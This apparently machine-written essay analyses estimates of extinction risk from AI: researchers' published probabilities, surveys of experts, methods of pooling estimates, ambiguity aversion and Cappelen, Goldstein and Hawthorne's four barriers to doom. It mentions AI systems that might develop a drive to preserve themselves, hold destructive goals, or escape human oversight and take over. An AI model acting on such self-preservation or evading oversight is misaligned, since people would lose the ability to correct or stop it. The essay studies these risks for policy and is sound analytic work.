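| Sceptics, after eight weeks | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried group, after eight weeks | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Existential risk and AI safety leaders | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

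### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 several people who build advanced AI publicly estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) traces this to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed. Common Dreams quotes Hubinger as saying that "the risk from present models is low", but that the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade is above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher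 estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Others described the risk without giving a number. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

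These figures come from people who chose to speak up, who were probably more worried than their colleagues, because a researcher who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand has little reason to announce it. The figures shouldn't be treated as a survey, but they show that some people close to the technology hold these views.

The time limits also make the numbers hard to compare. Irving's 50% had none, while Hubinger's 10% covered a decade. If the danger stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within seventy years would be

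1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52%.

The two may therefore hold much the same view. They may also disagree strongly, if Hubinger thinks most of the danger will come in the next decade and humanity will be fairly safe afterwards. Williams's figure assumes that governments and companies do nothing to slow down, so someone who expected them to act could accept the 70% and still have a low p(doom).

### What separates high estimates from low ones

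Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. The survey asked respondents how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical ideas, but it did not ask for a probability of extinction.

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. Other respondents saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself, and they were more worried. The two groups disagree about how AI will work, and further research might settle that disagreement. Even so, 77% of respondents agreed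 that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

People in the "tool" cluster also knew less about AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had fair or good knowledge of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

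Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. This may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak (−0.23), so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also had some participants read a short article with arguments about the danger, and they hardly changed their minds. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship. Unfamiliarity is an even less plausible explanation for the sceptics in the 2023 exercise, who spent eight weeks hearing the arguments.

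### Can anyone check these numbers?

How the question is asked can greatly change the answer. In a study connected with the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about extinction from AI in two ways. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage.

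If AI researchers are equally suggestible, the 5% median means very little. AI Impacts doubts that they are, partly because someone who means 0.0001% and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other rare events, also gave slightly higher estimates than the rest. AI Impacts adds that only one study has found such a large effect, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate. These replies are reasonable, but they support the order of magnitude more than the exact figure.

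We can check weather forecasts by counting how often it rains. Nobody can do this for extinction, so forecasters have to point to their success on other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group whose median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate. Three-quarters of this group gave extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI more than a 10% chance. Their accuracy suggests that they understand how fast AI is improving, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI surpasses people.

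AI researchers have also made large mistakes in forecasting capabilities. Those who answered the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, which put the theorems in the 2040s at the earliest. By October 2026, OpenAI was publishing collections of mathematical results from its AI. The researchers' forecast was too late, which is some reason to think that any danger will arrive sooner than they expected, but it does not show that they underestimated the size of the danger.

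Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. They say forecasters have no comparable past events to draw on, lack a theory of how AI would cause extinction, and cannot show that they are good at judging very small probabilities. For example, suppose someone gives 1% to each of a hundred unrelated disasters whose true chance is 0.1%. The chance that none of them happens is 90%, but it would still be 37% if the 1% forecasts were correct. Even after a hundred forecasts, we could not confidently tell an accurate forecaster from one who exaggerated tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a government should not impose heavy burdens on people on the basis of numbers that nobody can justify to those who reject them.

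AI Impacts replies that every AI policy, including doing nothing, already depends on a guess about the future. It would rather use the guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. It also thinks the surveys have refuted the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Both points seem correct, and they count against treating an unreliable estimate as zero.

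Narayanan and Kapoor avoid that mistake and recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, they called AI transformative and took seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They want institutional reform and regard making society more resilient as the most neglected defence. The remaining dispute is mainly about expensive measures, such as halting development, that make sense only if the risk is fairly high. To decide on those, a government would need a way to use the estimates or a rule for acting without them.

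### Five ways to be wrong, and three ways to combine them

Pooling the developer's three estimates gave a different figure with each formula, and a larger example helps to explain why. Suppose that five experts put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, 1%, 5%, 25% and 99%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.01 + 1 + 5 + 25 + 99) / 5 ≈ 26%.

The median, or middle estimate, is 5%. A third method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The five odds are 1 to 9,999, 1 to 99, 1 to 19, 1 to 3 and 99 to 1. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product:

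(1/9,999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/3 × 99)^(1/5) ≈ 1/14.2.

Odds of 1 to 14.2 correspond to a probability of 1/15.2, or about 6.6%.

The methods give different results because they measure distance differently. On the arithmetic scale, 0.01% and 1% are almost the same, while 99% is far from every other estimate, so it contributes nearly 20 of the 26 percentage points. On the odds scale, 99% is exactly as extreme as 1%, and the two cancel out. The 0.01% estimate is then the furthest from even odds and lowers the result. The median does not depend on how extreme the outer estimates are.

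| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 26% | 5% | 6.6% |
| 99% becomes 99.99% | 26% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 26% | 5% | 2.7% |
| Without the expert who says 99% | 7.8% | 3% | 1.1% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if exactly one of the experts has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that expert. It also suits calculations of expected deaths, because averaging the five experts' expected death tolls gives the same result as calculating the toll from their average probability. But one very high estimate keeps the mean high whatever the other experts think. If one of the five gives an estimate of 99%, the mean is at least 19.8%.

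The median protects against this because a single extreme estimate, high or low, can move it only as far as the next estimate. That is useful if some respondents misunderstood the question or wanted to influence the result. But the median also ignores how far the other estimates are from it. It would still be 5% if the two highest estimates were 6% and 7%, although the experts as a group would then be much less worried.

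The geometric mean of odds treats the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand as the large disagreement it is. It also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after their estimates are pooled. Suppose that all five experts see a test result that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which also multiplies the pooled odds by ten and raises the pooled probability to about 41%. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. If the experts update first, their new mean is 44%, but updating the old mean of 26% gives 78%. A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the test result should also increase our trust in the experts who expected it, and giving them more weight does raise the 44% to 78%.

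The weakness of the geometric mean is that a single estimate of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, however high the other estimates are. Seven people in the 2022 tournament answered zero, so an analyst would have to drop their estimates or replace them with some small positive number, and the choice of number would affect the result.

When questions resolve quickly, analysts can try several formulas for combining estimates and keep the one with the best record. They can't test formulas this way for extinction, so they have to choose one by deciding which assumptions about the experts are most plausible. The choice doesn't affect the conclusion if a 1% chance of extinction is substantial, because all three formulas combine the original five estimates into a figure above 1%, but it does if the threshold is 10%, which only the arithmetic mean exceeds.

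## Ellsberg's urns: whether an unknown probability is worse than a known one

Pooling widely varying expert estimates into a single figure, such as 26%, hides how uncertain that figure is. Many people would rather face a danger with a known 26% chance than one whose chance could be almost anything but averages 26%. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. If it is reasonable, the experts' disagreement is a reason to worry about AI more than their average estimate alone would suggest.

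### Two choices that no probabilities fit

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg proposed the best-known test of this preference in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. Would you rather win $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black? Now suppose the choice is between winning $100 if the ball is red or yellow, and winning $100 if it is black or yellow.

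Many people bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. Both bets have a known chance of winning, one-third for red and two-thirds for black or yellow. The bets they reject have unknown chances, anywhere from zero to two-thirds for black and from one-third to one for red or yellow.

Each choice looks sensible, but no set of probabilities can explain both. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities that a person gives to red, black and yellow. Someone who bets on red because it is more likely than black must think that

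r > b.

Someone who prefers black or yellow to red or yellow must think that

b + y > r + y.

Subtracting *y* from both sides leaves *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first line. The pair of choices also breaks the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first choice and wins both in the second, so it should not affect which bet a person prefers in either choice.

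Risk aversion does not explain the pattern. A risk-averse person might take $45 for certain over a coin toss for $100, because the second $50 is worth less to them than the first. But Ellsberg's bets all pay either $100 or nothing, so anyone who assigns probabilities to the colours should choose the bet with the better chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk. A person can also dislike unknown probabilities without being averse to risk, as when a gambler who loves roulette refuses to bet on horses he knows nothing about.

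Ellsberg relied on asking people, including eminent colleagues, rather than on a controlled experiment. Some, such as Paul Samuelson, kept to the sure-thing principle. Others broke it and stood by their choices after seeing the contradiction. Savage himself was one of them, and Ellsberg was "reluctant to try" him again. This is some evidence that the choices are not just slips, since people usually correct an arithmetical mistake once someone points it out.

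The preference for known odds can persist when those odds get slightly worse. In another version, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Ellsberg reports that many people still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held only 49 red balls. Most people also kept their choices after a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn came up half red, though they became somewhat less reluctant to use that urn.

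Ellsberg thought a situation could be ambiguous even with plenty of information, if that information was unreliable or conflicting. He mentions widely differing expectations as one sign of high ambiguity. The AI estimates fit this description, although an urn has a definite number of black balls, and it is less clear that extinction has a true probability for the experts to be wrong about.

### What later experiments found

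Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), reviewing the models and experiments that followed, call ambiguity aversion ubiquitous in the real world. The experimental results are more mixed. When people choose between bets like Ellsberg's, which offer a fair chance of winning a prize, typically about half or somewhat more avoid the unknown probability. Most of the others have no preference, and few prefer the unknown probability.

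Stefan Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen reviewed the experiments in 2015 and found that people tend to avoid ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, but often seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses. A person with a known 2% chance of winning may prefer an unknown chance, which could be much better than 2%. A person who will probably lose may also prefer ambiguity, because the true chance of losing could be lower than it seems.

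Extinction is a loss, so whether people dislike ambiguity about it may depend on how likely they already think it is. Someone who expects AI to be safe could find the experts' disagreement alarming, while someone who expects it to cause extinction could find the disagreement hopeful. Experiments with small sums of money are a weak guide to how people feel about extinction, and they don't show what people should prefer.

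### Three formulas for disliking ambiguity

Economists have developed several models of such preferences, and *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys many of them. Three of these models start from a credal set *C*, the set of probability functions that a person considers reasonable. Each function *P* in *C* gives an option *f* an expected utility, E_P[u(f)], the average utility of the option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities under *P*.

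Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. It values an option by its lowest expected utility:

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)].

The person then chooses the option with the highest value. The worst case for the bet on black is that the urn has no black balls, so the bet is worth nothing.

Alpha-maxmin also counts the best case. It gives a weight α, between 0 and 1, to the lowest expected utility and the remaining weight to the highest:

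V(f) = α × min E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max E_P[u(f)].

With α = 1 this is the maxmin rule. A person with α above one-half is usually described as cautious.

Ellsberg had suggested a related rule in 1961. It combines the worst case with the person's best estimate, and gives the estimate more weight the more confident the person is in it. The table applies the three rules to the urn. Each percentage is the known chance of winning $100 that the person would consider as good as the bet. For Ellsberg's rule, the person's best estimate is that a third of the balls are of each colour.

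| Bet | Chance of winning | Maxmin | Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.7 | Ellsberg's rule, 25% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 33% | 53% | 42% |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

All three rules rank red above black, and black or yellow above red or yellow, so they all reproduce the common choices.

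The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses every probability function in the set and not only the extremes. The person gives each function a weight μ(P) for how plausible it is, and the value of an option is

V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)]),

where the sum is over all the functions in the set. The function φ expresses the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the person simply averages the probabilities and ambiguity makes no difference. If it curves so that a fall in expected utility matters more than an equal rise, the person is ambiguity-averse. The curvature of *u*, by contrast, expresses the attitude to risk, so the model separates the two attitudes. Its drawback for AI is that it needs a weight for each estimate, and people who cannot agree on the chance of extinction may not agree on those weights either.

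### An extinction probability between 0.1% and 50%

Suppose that a government considers any extinction probability from 0.1% to 50% reasonable. It uses alpha-maxmin with 70% of the weight on the worst case, and compares only survival with extinction. The decision weight, the number it uses in place of a probability, is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 0.1% ≈ 35%.

The government should therefore treat the system like one with a known 35% chance of causing extinction. The maxmin rule would give 50%. The smooth model gives about 29% if both ends of the range are equally plausible, φ is the logarithm, and utility is 1 for survival and 0 for extinction. A government neutral about ambiguity would average the two ends and get 25%.

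The 35% is a decision weight, not an estimate of the risk. If the same government gives a 0.1% to 50% chance that the system will cure a disease, the worst case is the low probability, so the decision weight on the cure is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 15%. The same range of probabilities yields 35% for a harm and 15% for a benefit, which could not happen if the rule measured likelihood. Ellsberg makes a similar point about his own rule, saying that the cautious person does not expect the worst but acts as though it were somewhat more likely than the best estimate suggests.

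A jury deciding whether a risk is substantial therefore could not take the 35% as evidence that a developer knew of a 35% chance of killing everyone. At most, the number could support the claim that a risk of unknown size needs more justification than one with a known probability in the middle of the range.

The result also depends almost entirely on the top of the range. If new evidence lowered the bottom from 0.1% to one in a billion, the decision weight would still be about 35%. If one credible expert raised the top to 90%, the decision weight would be 63%. With the original range, it would fall below a 1% threshold only if the government gave the worst case less than 2% of the weight. So in practice the important decision is which estimates to count as reasonable, and alpha-maxmin doesn't help with that.

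Ellsberg's rule is less sensitive to the extremes because it includes a best estimate. If the best estimate is 5%, the median among AI researchers, and confidence in it is 90%, the decision weight is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. With 50% confidence, the weight is 27.5%. The rule seems an improvement because it uses more of what the experts said, but few people would claim to be 90% confident in the median of a survey.

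### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

Ambiguity aversion can look much less sensible when a person makes several decisions in a row. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show this with a version of Ellsberg's urn. Suppose a gambler who follows the maxmin rule plans to make a bet that wins on black or yellow. She first hears whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins. If not, she must choose between red and black. The chance of black is then between zero and two-thirds, while the chance of red is between one-third and one. Red has the better worst case, so she switches to it. She ends up with a bet that wins on red or yellow, which she had ranked below her original plan.

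There are three ways she might deal with this, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein find all of them embarrassing.

- If she fails to foresee the switch, she may pay a small fee for the chance to bet on black or yellow, and then change her mind. She has paid for a bet on red or yellow that she could have had for nothing.
- If she foresees the switch, she will prefer not to hear whether the ball is yellow. With a $100 prize and utility equal to money, she would pay up to about $33 to avoid the news.
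- If she forces herself to keep to her plan, money she has already spent can affect her choice. Suppose that yellow wins only if she pays an extra $30 at the start. If she pays, her best plan is to choose black when the ball is not yellow. If the extra cost is $40, she does not pay and chooses red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, both situations offer the same choice between red and black, and only the money she has spent is different.

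The second problem is the most worrying for AI policy. A regulator with similar preferences might turn down a free safety test because it expects to dislike the decision it would make afterwards.

Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the gambler turns down the news about the yellow ball because it comes with a choice she expects to make badly by her present standards, just as someone trying to quit smoking may refuse to keep cigarettes in the house. She is not averse to information as such, since hearing the news would never leave her worse off if she could commit in advance to choosing black. In Siniscalchi's view, a theory can have any two of three attractive features: it can allow every kind of attitude to ambiguity, have people carry out their original plans, and have them ignore past costs and outcomes no longer possible. Which one to give up is partly a matter of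 taste. He agrees that the gambler who pays for nothing is irrational, but sees no reason for the others to be embarrassed.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with smoking. They argue that a craving is physical and a smoker cannot reason it away, whereas the gambler's attitude to ambiguity is part of how she chooses to think about uncertainty, so she can change it if it leads to absurd results. Siniscalchi answers that she may have thought it over and kept her preferences. That seems enough to show that she is coherent, but it is a weaker defence for a regulator, which has to explain to other people why it refused evidence about their safety. The regulator could instead make the commitment that the gambler lacks, for example by publishing before the test how it will respond to each result.

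Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of the original choices that doesn't treat them as rational. In everyday life, a stranger who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can manipulate them, so it is wise to be wary. People may carry this habit into an experiment where nobody is trying to cheat them. If so, avoiding the unknown urn is a mistake, but avoiding an unknown probability is still sensible when an interested party can influence it. AI may be closer to that situation, because the developers who supply much of the evidence about their systems also profit from releasing them. This is a reason to distrust the evidence even if ambiguity aversion is irrational.

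Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that the usual models have not shown ambiguity aversion to be rational, and he calls it at best "semi-rational". But he thinks the critics go too far if they conclude that people should always act on a single probability. When the evidence supports a range of probabilities, picking one is arbitrary, so a person has good reason to look for a choice that does not depend on that pick. Nehring's argument at least shows that one can take ambiguity seriously without always giving extra weight to the worst case, though whether people should hold imprecise beliefs at all is a separate question.

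### Deciding for people who did not choose the risk

Someone who avoids the unknown urn gives up only their own chance of a better bet, but a government's choice about an ambiguous risk affects other people. Avoiding the risk may use their money or deny them a useful technology, and accepting it may lead to their deaths. *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve, 2018) begins with a decision of this kind. In 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading around the world, and the British government had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough vaccine for everyone. The alternative was to keep a limited supply at a much lower cost.

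Rowe and Voorhoeve argue that decision-makers may be cautious when probabilities are unknown and give something up to avoid the uncertainty. They also treat uncertainty as a burden that may fall more heavily on some people than others. A farmer on poor land, for example, has more to fear from an unpredictable climate than an office worker in a mild region. On this view, an AI developer should consider who bears the uncertainty as well as the average harm. That counts against a company that would make large profits from an AI system while exposing people who gain little from it to a danger of unknown probability.

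One might also defend caution by appealing to the attitudes of the people affected. If most of them either dislike ambiguity or are neutral about it, and few enjoy it, then a mild aversion is a fair compromise. But this argument relies mainly on evidence from choices about gains. If people are often neutral about ambiguity or even seek it when a loss is likely, a government that copied their attitudes would be cautious about some catastrophes and not others, depending on how likely each seemed. It is hard to see why that would be fair to people who never agreed to the risk. There is no obvious way to find out the attitudes of people not yet born.

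Ambiguity aversion can also conflict with equality. Suppose an epidemic threatens two towns. Under one policy, exactly one town will die, but nobody can put odds on which. Under the other, either both towns will die or neither will, again with unknown odds. Many egalitarians would prefer the second policy because everyone shares the same fate. But the number of deaths is certain under the first policy and ambiguous under the second, so aversion to ambiguity about the total favors the first. Rowe and Voorhoeve identify this tension without claiming that one concern always outweighs the other. A risk of extinction is an extreme version of the second policy. Extinction would leave no survivors to be better off than the victims, so if it is worse than a disaster that some people survive, the reason must be something other than inequality.

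The theory also faces a version of the problem with sequential decisions. In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2020) uses a new two-stage Ellsberg experiment to challenge the theory's core principle.

### When stopping is ambiguous too

Stopping AI development may also carry ambiguous risks, unlike the alternatives considered so far, which were safe or had known odds. A world without advanced AI might fail to prevent an engineered pandemic, or a less careful country might build the technology in secret. If the chance of an equally bad catastrophe after stopping is also between 0.1% and 50%, both options have a decision weight of 35%, and alpha-maxmin doesn't favour either.

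Small differences between the ranges change the answer. If the chance after stopping is between 1% and 10%, its decision weight is 7.3% and the government should stop. If the range is 5% to 60%, the weight is 43.5% and the government should continue. A general policy of worst-case reasoning would not avoid this problem, because the government would still have to decide which option has the worse worst case.

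People may also underestimate how ambiguous the familiar option is. Ellsberg observed that his rule favours existing practices over innovations, since people tend to know the odds of what they already do, but he added that their confidence may be "self-deceptive" if they have overlooked some danger. Researchers have spent years imagining how AI could cause extinction and much less time imagining how its absence could. A narrow range of probabilities for the risk of stopping AI might therefore reflect less attention rather than a smaller risk. It is also easy to make the opposite error and invent remote dangers of stopping so that the two options look equally uncertain.

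Even for someone who is sure that extinction is the main danger, ambiguity aversion can favor or oppose funding work to prevent it. Suppose a donor can fund a safety project or give the money to a hospital that will certainly save a few lives. If the project is sure to prevent extinction but might be unnecessary, funding it guarantees a good future, and an ambiguity-averse donor should choose it. If the project is necessary but might fail, its effect is unknown while the hospital guarantees a small benefit, so the same donor may choose the hospital. Most real safety research is closer to the second case, since nobody can promise that it will work.

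Risk aversion doesn't settle the matter either. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long, happy future also raise the chance of a long, miserable one. Someone who gives enough extra weight to the worst outcomes might therefore prefer extinction to a gamble on the future. This argument doesn't depend on ambiguity, since it would work just as well if every probability were known exactly.

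Nehring offers a useful test for cases in which several options each have a frightening worst case or an attractive best one. He changes Pascal's wager to include finite rewards and more than twenty rival gods, each of whom rewards only his own followers. With Nehring's payoffs, following one god is better than following none only if that god has more than a 5% chance of existing. The evidence for all the gods is equally poor. A hopeful person could assign a probability above 5% to any one of them, but not to all of them at once, because the probabilities would add up to more than 100%. Nehring concludes that the person has no good reason to choose any of them.

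The same test can show that fears are inflated. If a government gave a 35% weight to each of ten mutually exclusive ways for civilisation to end, it could not defend all ten as probabilities, because they would add up to 350%. If there were only two such dangers, one from building AI and one from stopping, the weights would add up to 70%, which is not contradictory. The government would then need better evidence about the two dangers, or a reason to treat them differently, because its dislike of ambiguity applies to both.

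## Four ways to survive advanced AI: reasoning with a range of probabilities

A single estimate of extinction risk combines guesses about how powerful AI will become, whether governments will ban it, what goals it will have and whether people will be able to switch it off. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) estimate each of these separately and multiply the results. Their method helps to explain why estimates differ so much, though it doesn't remove the uncertainty.

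### Four barriers between AI and disaster

The three philosophers begin with a two-step argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step is wrong, and the philosophers describe two main ways each could be wrong.

- **Technical barrier:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
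- **Cultural barrier:** humanity bans research into such systems, and the ban lasts.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity avoids doom if any one of the four barriers holds. Cappelen and colleagues count near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful human choice as doom, and they consider a period of a few thousand years. Both decisions make their estimates higher than estimates of literal extinction this century. The long period especially reduces the chance that oversight will work, because a safety system with a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year has about a 95% chance of doing so within 3,000 years.

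The authors see problems with every barrier. AI may help design better AI, and millions of systems with only roughly human abilities could still be dangerous if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A ban would require rival countries to give up the benefits of AI together. Competition for resources and human attempts to control AI could bring its goals into conflict with ours. Oversight depends on fallible people and equipment, and AI may gain new abilities before anyone has safeguards against them.

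Let F₁, F₂, F₃ and F₄ be the failures of the four barriers, in the order listed. Then

P(doom) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃),

where the vertical bar means "given". The authors compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins. Humanity survives at the first head and dies only if all four coins land tails. Their table gives the views of five imaginary people, each of whom estimates the chance that a barrier holds if the earlier ones have failed.

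| Estimator | Technical | Cultural | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each barrier is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so over four barriers their estimates of the chance of doom differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Small disagreements grow in the same way. If the moderate optimist gave each barrier a 40% chance of failing instead of 50%, the chance of doom would be 2.6%, and with 60% it would be 13%. The paper also includes a hesitant pessimist, who gives each barrier between a 5% and a 25% chance of holding, which puts the chance of doom between about 32%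 and 81% (the paper gives the lower figure as 24%, which seems to be an arithmetic error).

Cappelen and colleagues reject strong optimism and conclude that the chance of doom is at least 5%, arguing that a lower figure requires a lot of confidence. Even someone who gives the first two barriers together an 80% chance of saving us needs at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will work to bring the chance of doom down to 5%. But this doesn't require much confidence in either one, since a 50% chance of success for each is enough. Getting the chance of doom below 1% would be much harder, because alignment and oversight would each need about a 78% chance of success.

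Each barrier's probability of failing must also be conditional on the earlier barriers having failed. Suppose we don't know whether we live in an easy world, where each barrier has a 10% chance of failing, or a hard one, where each has a 90% chance. If the two worlds are equally likely, each barrier considered alone has a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is 0.01% in the easy world and 65.6% in the hard one, which averages to about 33%. Multiplying the four 50% chances would give only 6.25%, because it ignores that the first failure is evidence that we are in the hard world, where the other barriers are likely to fail too.

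### Missing barriers and slow disasters

Dung (2025) objects in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that the list of barriers may be incomplete. Many superhuman AI systems might keep one another in check, so that none could take over even if most had goals that conflict with ours. Humans may have survived one another for a similar reason: no single person can kill everyone, and large groups find it hard to coordinate. Anyone who overlooks such possibilities will overestimate the danger. Adding a fifth barrier called "anything else" would not help much, because people cannot estimate the chance of scenarios they have never considered.

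Dung therefore treats the product as an upper bound on the risk. Adding up the probabilities of specific disasters gives a lower bound, since the list of disasters may be incomplete too. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

In their response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and are willing to add a fifth barrier, in which AI systems restrain one another. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They argue that if you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss a party, a friend who stays away will probably have one of them. This comparison makes their method look somewhat more reliable than it is, because we know a great deal about why people miss parties and have never seen a civilisation survive advanced AI. A fifth barrier with a 50% chance of holding would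 reduce the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk from 6.25% to about 3%.

Another objection is that the product could be too low. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh argues that a single barrier may not be enough to save us. Before the financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves, and the banking system seemed sound until a shock exposed its weakness. Widespread use of AI could weaken political, economic and military institutions in a similar way, even if no AI becomes superintelligent. Vredenburgh would also count it as a catastrophe if people survived but had extremely low wellbeing.

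Cappelen and colleagues answer that if AI slowly causes extinction, it was powerful enough to do so, and the technical barrier had therefore failed. This keeps the formula valid by definition. But anyone who gave the technical barrier a 50% chance of holding while thinking only of superintelligence should now lower that estimate. The product is an upper bound only if the estimates account for slow disasters.

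### Keeping several estimates at once

Suppose the developer has read these arguments and still finds 0.01%, 6.25% and 66% all defensible. It can keep all three in a credal set:

C = {P₁, P₂, P₃}, with P₁(doom) = 0.01%, P₂(doom) = 6.25% and P₃(doom) = 66%.

Each member of the set is a complete probability function, so it assigns a probability to every relevant event, not only to doom. The set therefore contains more information than the range from 0.01% to 66%. For example, suppose the developer must choose between two systems. The first has between a 0.01% and 30% chance of causing extinction, and the second has between a 0.02% and 60% chance. The ranges overlap, so they do not show which system is safer. But if the second is twice as dangerous as the first according to every member of the set, the developer should prefer the first.

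According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard way to learn from evidence is to update every member of the set separately. If a test result is ten times as likely when doom is coming as when it is not, the three estimates rise to about 0.1%, 40% and 95%. A second such result would raise the lowest estimate to only just under 1%, and a third would raise it to 9%.

The philosopher James Joyce argues that imprecise beliefs are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", not just a concession to human limitations. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before attacking it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems unjustified, and a better memory or a faster computer would not help. Seamus Bradley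 objects for a similar reason to choosing between 0.75 and 0.75001 for a climate forecast.

Ignorance does not always call for a range, however. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) repeats Joyce's example of drawing a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards one side is matched by another equally biased towards the other. You know nothing about the bias of the coin you draw, but the symmetry supports a probability of exactly 50% for heads. The arguments about AI have no such symmetry.

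### Five tests of a substantial risk

The developer's three estimates fall on both sides of a 1% threshold. There are at least five ways to decide whether the risk is substantial.

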